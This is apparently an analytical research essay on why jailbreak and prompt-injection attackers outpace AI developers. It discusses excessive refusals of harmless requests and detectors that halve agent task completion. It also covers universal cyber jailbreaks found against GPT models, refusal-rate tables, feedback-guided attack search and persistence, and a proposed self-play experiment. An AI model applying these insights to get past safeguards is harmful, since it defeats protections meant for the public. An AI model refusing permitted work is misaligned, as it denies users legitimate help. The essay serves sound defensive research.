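In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent.

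Expert time has therefore not kept rising 40-fold every six months. But cybersecurity is harder to defend than biology, because so many requests are dual-use. Six hours is a big improvement if the better comparison is the 10 minutes that Davies gives for harms outside biology.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial gain, but a refusal rate on a company's own tests doesn't measure how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model.

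Investment can explain why some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. It explains less convincingly why attackers are ahead at all, because the developers of the best-defended models almost certainly outspend most of their attackers. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400. That excludes the years it takes to become an expert, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

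The investment explanation could still prove right in the long run. Another 40-fold increase would raise seven hours to 280, or seven weeks of full-time work. That might discourage most criminals, though probably not a well-funded group with several experts.

### How false refusals hold defenders back

UK AISI says biology may also be better defended because developers can block more requests in a category with few harmless uses. The difference between 5 hours and 10 minutes therefore fits both the false-refusal and investment explanations.

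OpenAI's figures for successive models are more informative, because they show safety and false refusals together. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives these results for biology requests, measuring only the models' own responses without any safety classifier:

| Model | Severe requests: response not unsafe | Harmless requests: no excessive refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
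| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.4 and was almost as safe on severe requests, but it was less safe on dual-use ones. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, excessive refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while unsafe responses to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

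Both measures improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can evidently loosen the limit through better training, even if a single release sometimes improves on one measure and gets worse on the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra again improved on both, but the company also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing defensive security work.

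Separate detectors can interfere far more with an agent's ordinary tasks. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the detector PIGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by nearly half, from 74% to 39%.

Defenders have to limit false refusals, but attackers have no comparable limit because a jailbreak doesn't have to be good for anything else. This limit would barely constrain a defender that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Much of its effect comes from uncertainty about unfamiliar requests, which is also why defences fail on new attacks. The exception is dual-use work, where the text of a request may not be enough to tell whether it is harmful.

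### Which advantages depend on feedback

Moving last helps an attacker only if they can learn something about the finished defence, either by reading how it works or by testing attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues report figures that roughly separate the effects of the two. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, static attacks beat the defence MELON 23% of the time. A search that used only the results of its own attempts succeeded 76% of the time, and one that also used information about MELON's design succeeded 95% of the time.

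Access to results was therefore associated with a gain of 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the design with another 19. Some of the 53 points must come from having more attempts, because the search could make hundreds and keep the best. These figures also cover only one defence on one model. Still, an attacker who moved last without any feedback would have lost much of the benefit of moving last.

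Attackers can succeed through persistence alone, without learning anything. In the human competition, participants beat one of the defended versions of GPT-5 Mini even though only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against it. At that rate, a crowd needs only 347 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Persistence is less useful for harmful projects with many steps. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks. If each of 50 turns needed its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak had a 90% chance of working, the attacker would get through all 50 without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. The attacker can repeat a failed turn, but every failure gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this problem, and finding one usually takes a search guided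 by feedback.

Attackers get feedback when they practice for free on open-weight models, so this practice is hardly a rival to the feedback explanation. These models also have few lasting protections. UK AISI notes that anyone can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off the surrounding safeguards.

Publication incentives probably affect the speed of automation more than they affect who is ahead. Researchers also get less credit for attacks than the number of attack papers might suggest. Carlini and colleagues write that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once to show a new kind of failure. Defenders can also train on published attacks.

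### Both sides can use the same judge

The most serious problem with the feedback explanation is that developers can get the same success signal as attackers, by running the same judge model on the same attempts and recording every success. *Claudini* recommends that developers adopt automated attack design as the minimum standard for testing their defences, which would give them the attackers' tools too.

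Developers often have better feedback than attackers. They can read a model's internal activations, make as many attempts as their budget allows without losing an account, and study all their users' conversations. If the quality of feedback alone decided the contest, developers should be winning.

Suppose both sides see the same 1,000 attempts, and one of them works. An attacker who wanted one harmful answer has finished. The developer has learned about one weakness and must work out which other inputs would succeed for the same reason. A repair that is too narrow will leave the model open to variants of the attack, while one that is too broad will make it refuse harmless requests. The 999 failures help the developer even less, because they may not provide any information about the kinds of attack that nobody tried.

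On this view, attackers are ahead because the success signal gives them all the information they need but gives developers only part of what they need. If this is right, attackers should struggle when their attacks have to generalize, and defenders should do well when their defenses don't have to.

Some evidence supports both. In one test in *Claudini*, the best earlier method reached almost zero loss on the single harmful request used for optimization but succeeded on only 48% of 40 other requests. It had overfitted, much as a defence does when its developer trains it on a few known attacks. The best agent-designed method overfitted less, succeeding on 80% of the other requests.

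Some defences against prompt injection avoid the need to generalize by having the agent decide what to do before it reads any outside material. An instruction hidden in a web page then arrives too late to change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In those scenarios, an attacker would learn nothing from even a perfect success signal, since no wording would change the result. But this design works only for tasks the agent can plan in advance, and Nasr and colleagues say it noticeably reduces the agent's usefulness. It also can't protect against requests for harmful text, because the model has to read the request to answer it.

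These examples support the idea that attackers and defenders have to infer different things from the same signal. They don't show how much of the attackers' lead this difference explains, or how much of the lead would remain if neither side had the last move.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A developer could test this by training an attacker and a defender together through self-play, then freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it with as much computing power as the original attacker used. Prompt injections would be the best place to start, because the result wouldn't depend on a judge model's mistakes.

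The main measurement would be the share of unfamiliar scenarios in which each attacker succeeds within, say, ten attempts. If the new attacker did no better than the original one, the defender would have learned a defense that works against more than the attacker it trained with. The attacker's feedback would then give it no special advantage when both sides have equal resources. If the new attacker did much better, the cause could be its feedback or the advantage of moving last, and the experiment would need further comparisons to tell which.

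One comparison would use a second new attacker with the same starting model, computing power and number of attempts, but no results from the frozen defender, though it could practise on other models. The gap between the two new attackers would show how much feedback from this defence helps. If persistence were the main explanation, the attacker without feedback would do almost as well. Keeping the number of attempts small would make luck easier to rule out. At the 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed only about 0.5% of the time.

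Testing the effect of moving last would then take several rounds, in each of which the defender trains against the latest attacker's successes, again with equal computing power, and then faces a new attacker. If each new attacker did as well as the one before, the defender would only be repairing individual weaknesses, and whoever moved last would keep winning. The defender would be learning something more general if the attackers' success rate fell from round to round.

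The same set-up could test two of the other explanations. Researchers could give the defender ten times the attacker's computing power to measure how much investment helps. Separately, they could let the defender refuse 5% of harmless requests instead of 0.1% to measure how much the limit on false refusals weakens the defense. If neither change had much effect, the difficulty of generalizing would look more like the main obstacle.

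For the computing power to be equal, the new attacker's total would have to include any practice on easier targets that it needed before it could learn anything. The experiment would also need several training runs, because results vary, and many scenarios. With 29 scenarios, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the search and the best individual in the 2025 competition. With 300 scenarios, the standard error would be about 3 points.

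The closest existing result comes from Yin and colleagues, whose small attacker could beat the finished GPT-5.6 only after practising on easier models. The number of attempts alone can't explain that success, because the attacker had also made many attempts, without success, when it trained directly on GPT-5.6.

But the result doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the advantage of moving last, because GPT-5.6 never had a chance to respond. The computing budgets were also unequal. The attacker was a small model, while OpenAI had trained its own attacker on a scale few others could match. A new attacker with an equal budget might therefore do even better. *GPT-Red* gives no result for a newly trained attacker, but OpenAI already has the models and computing power to run that test.
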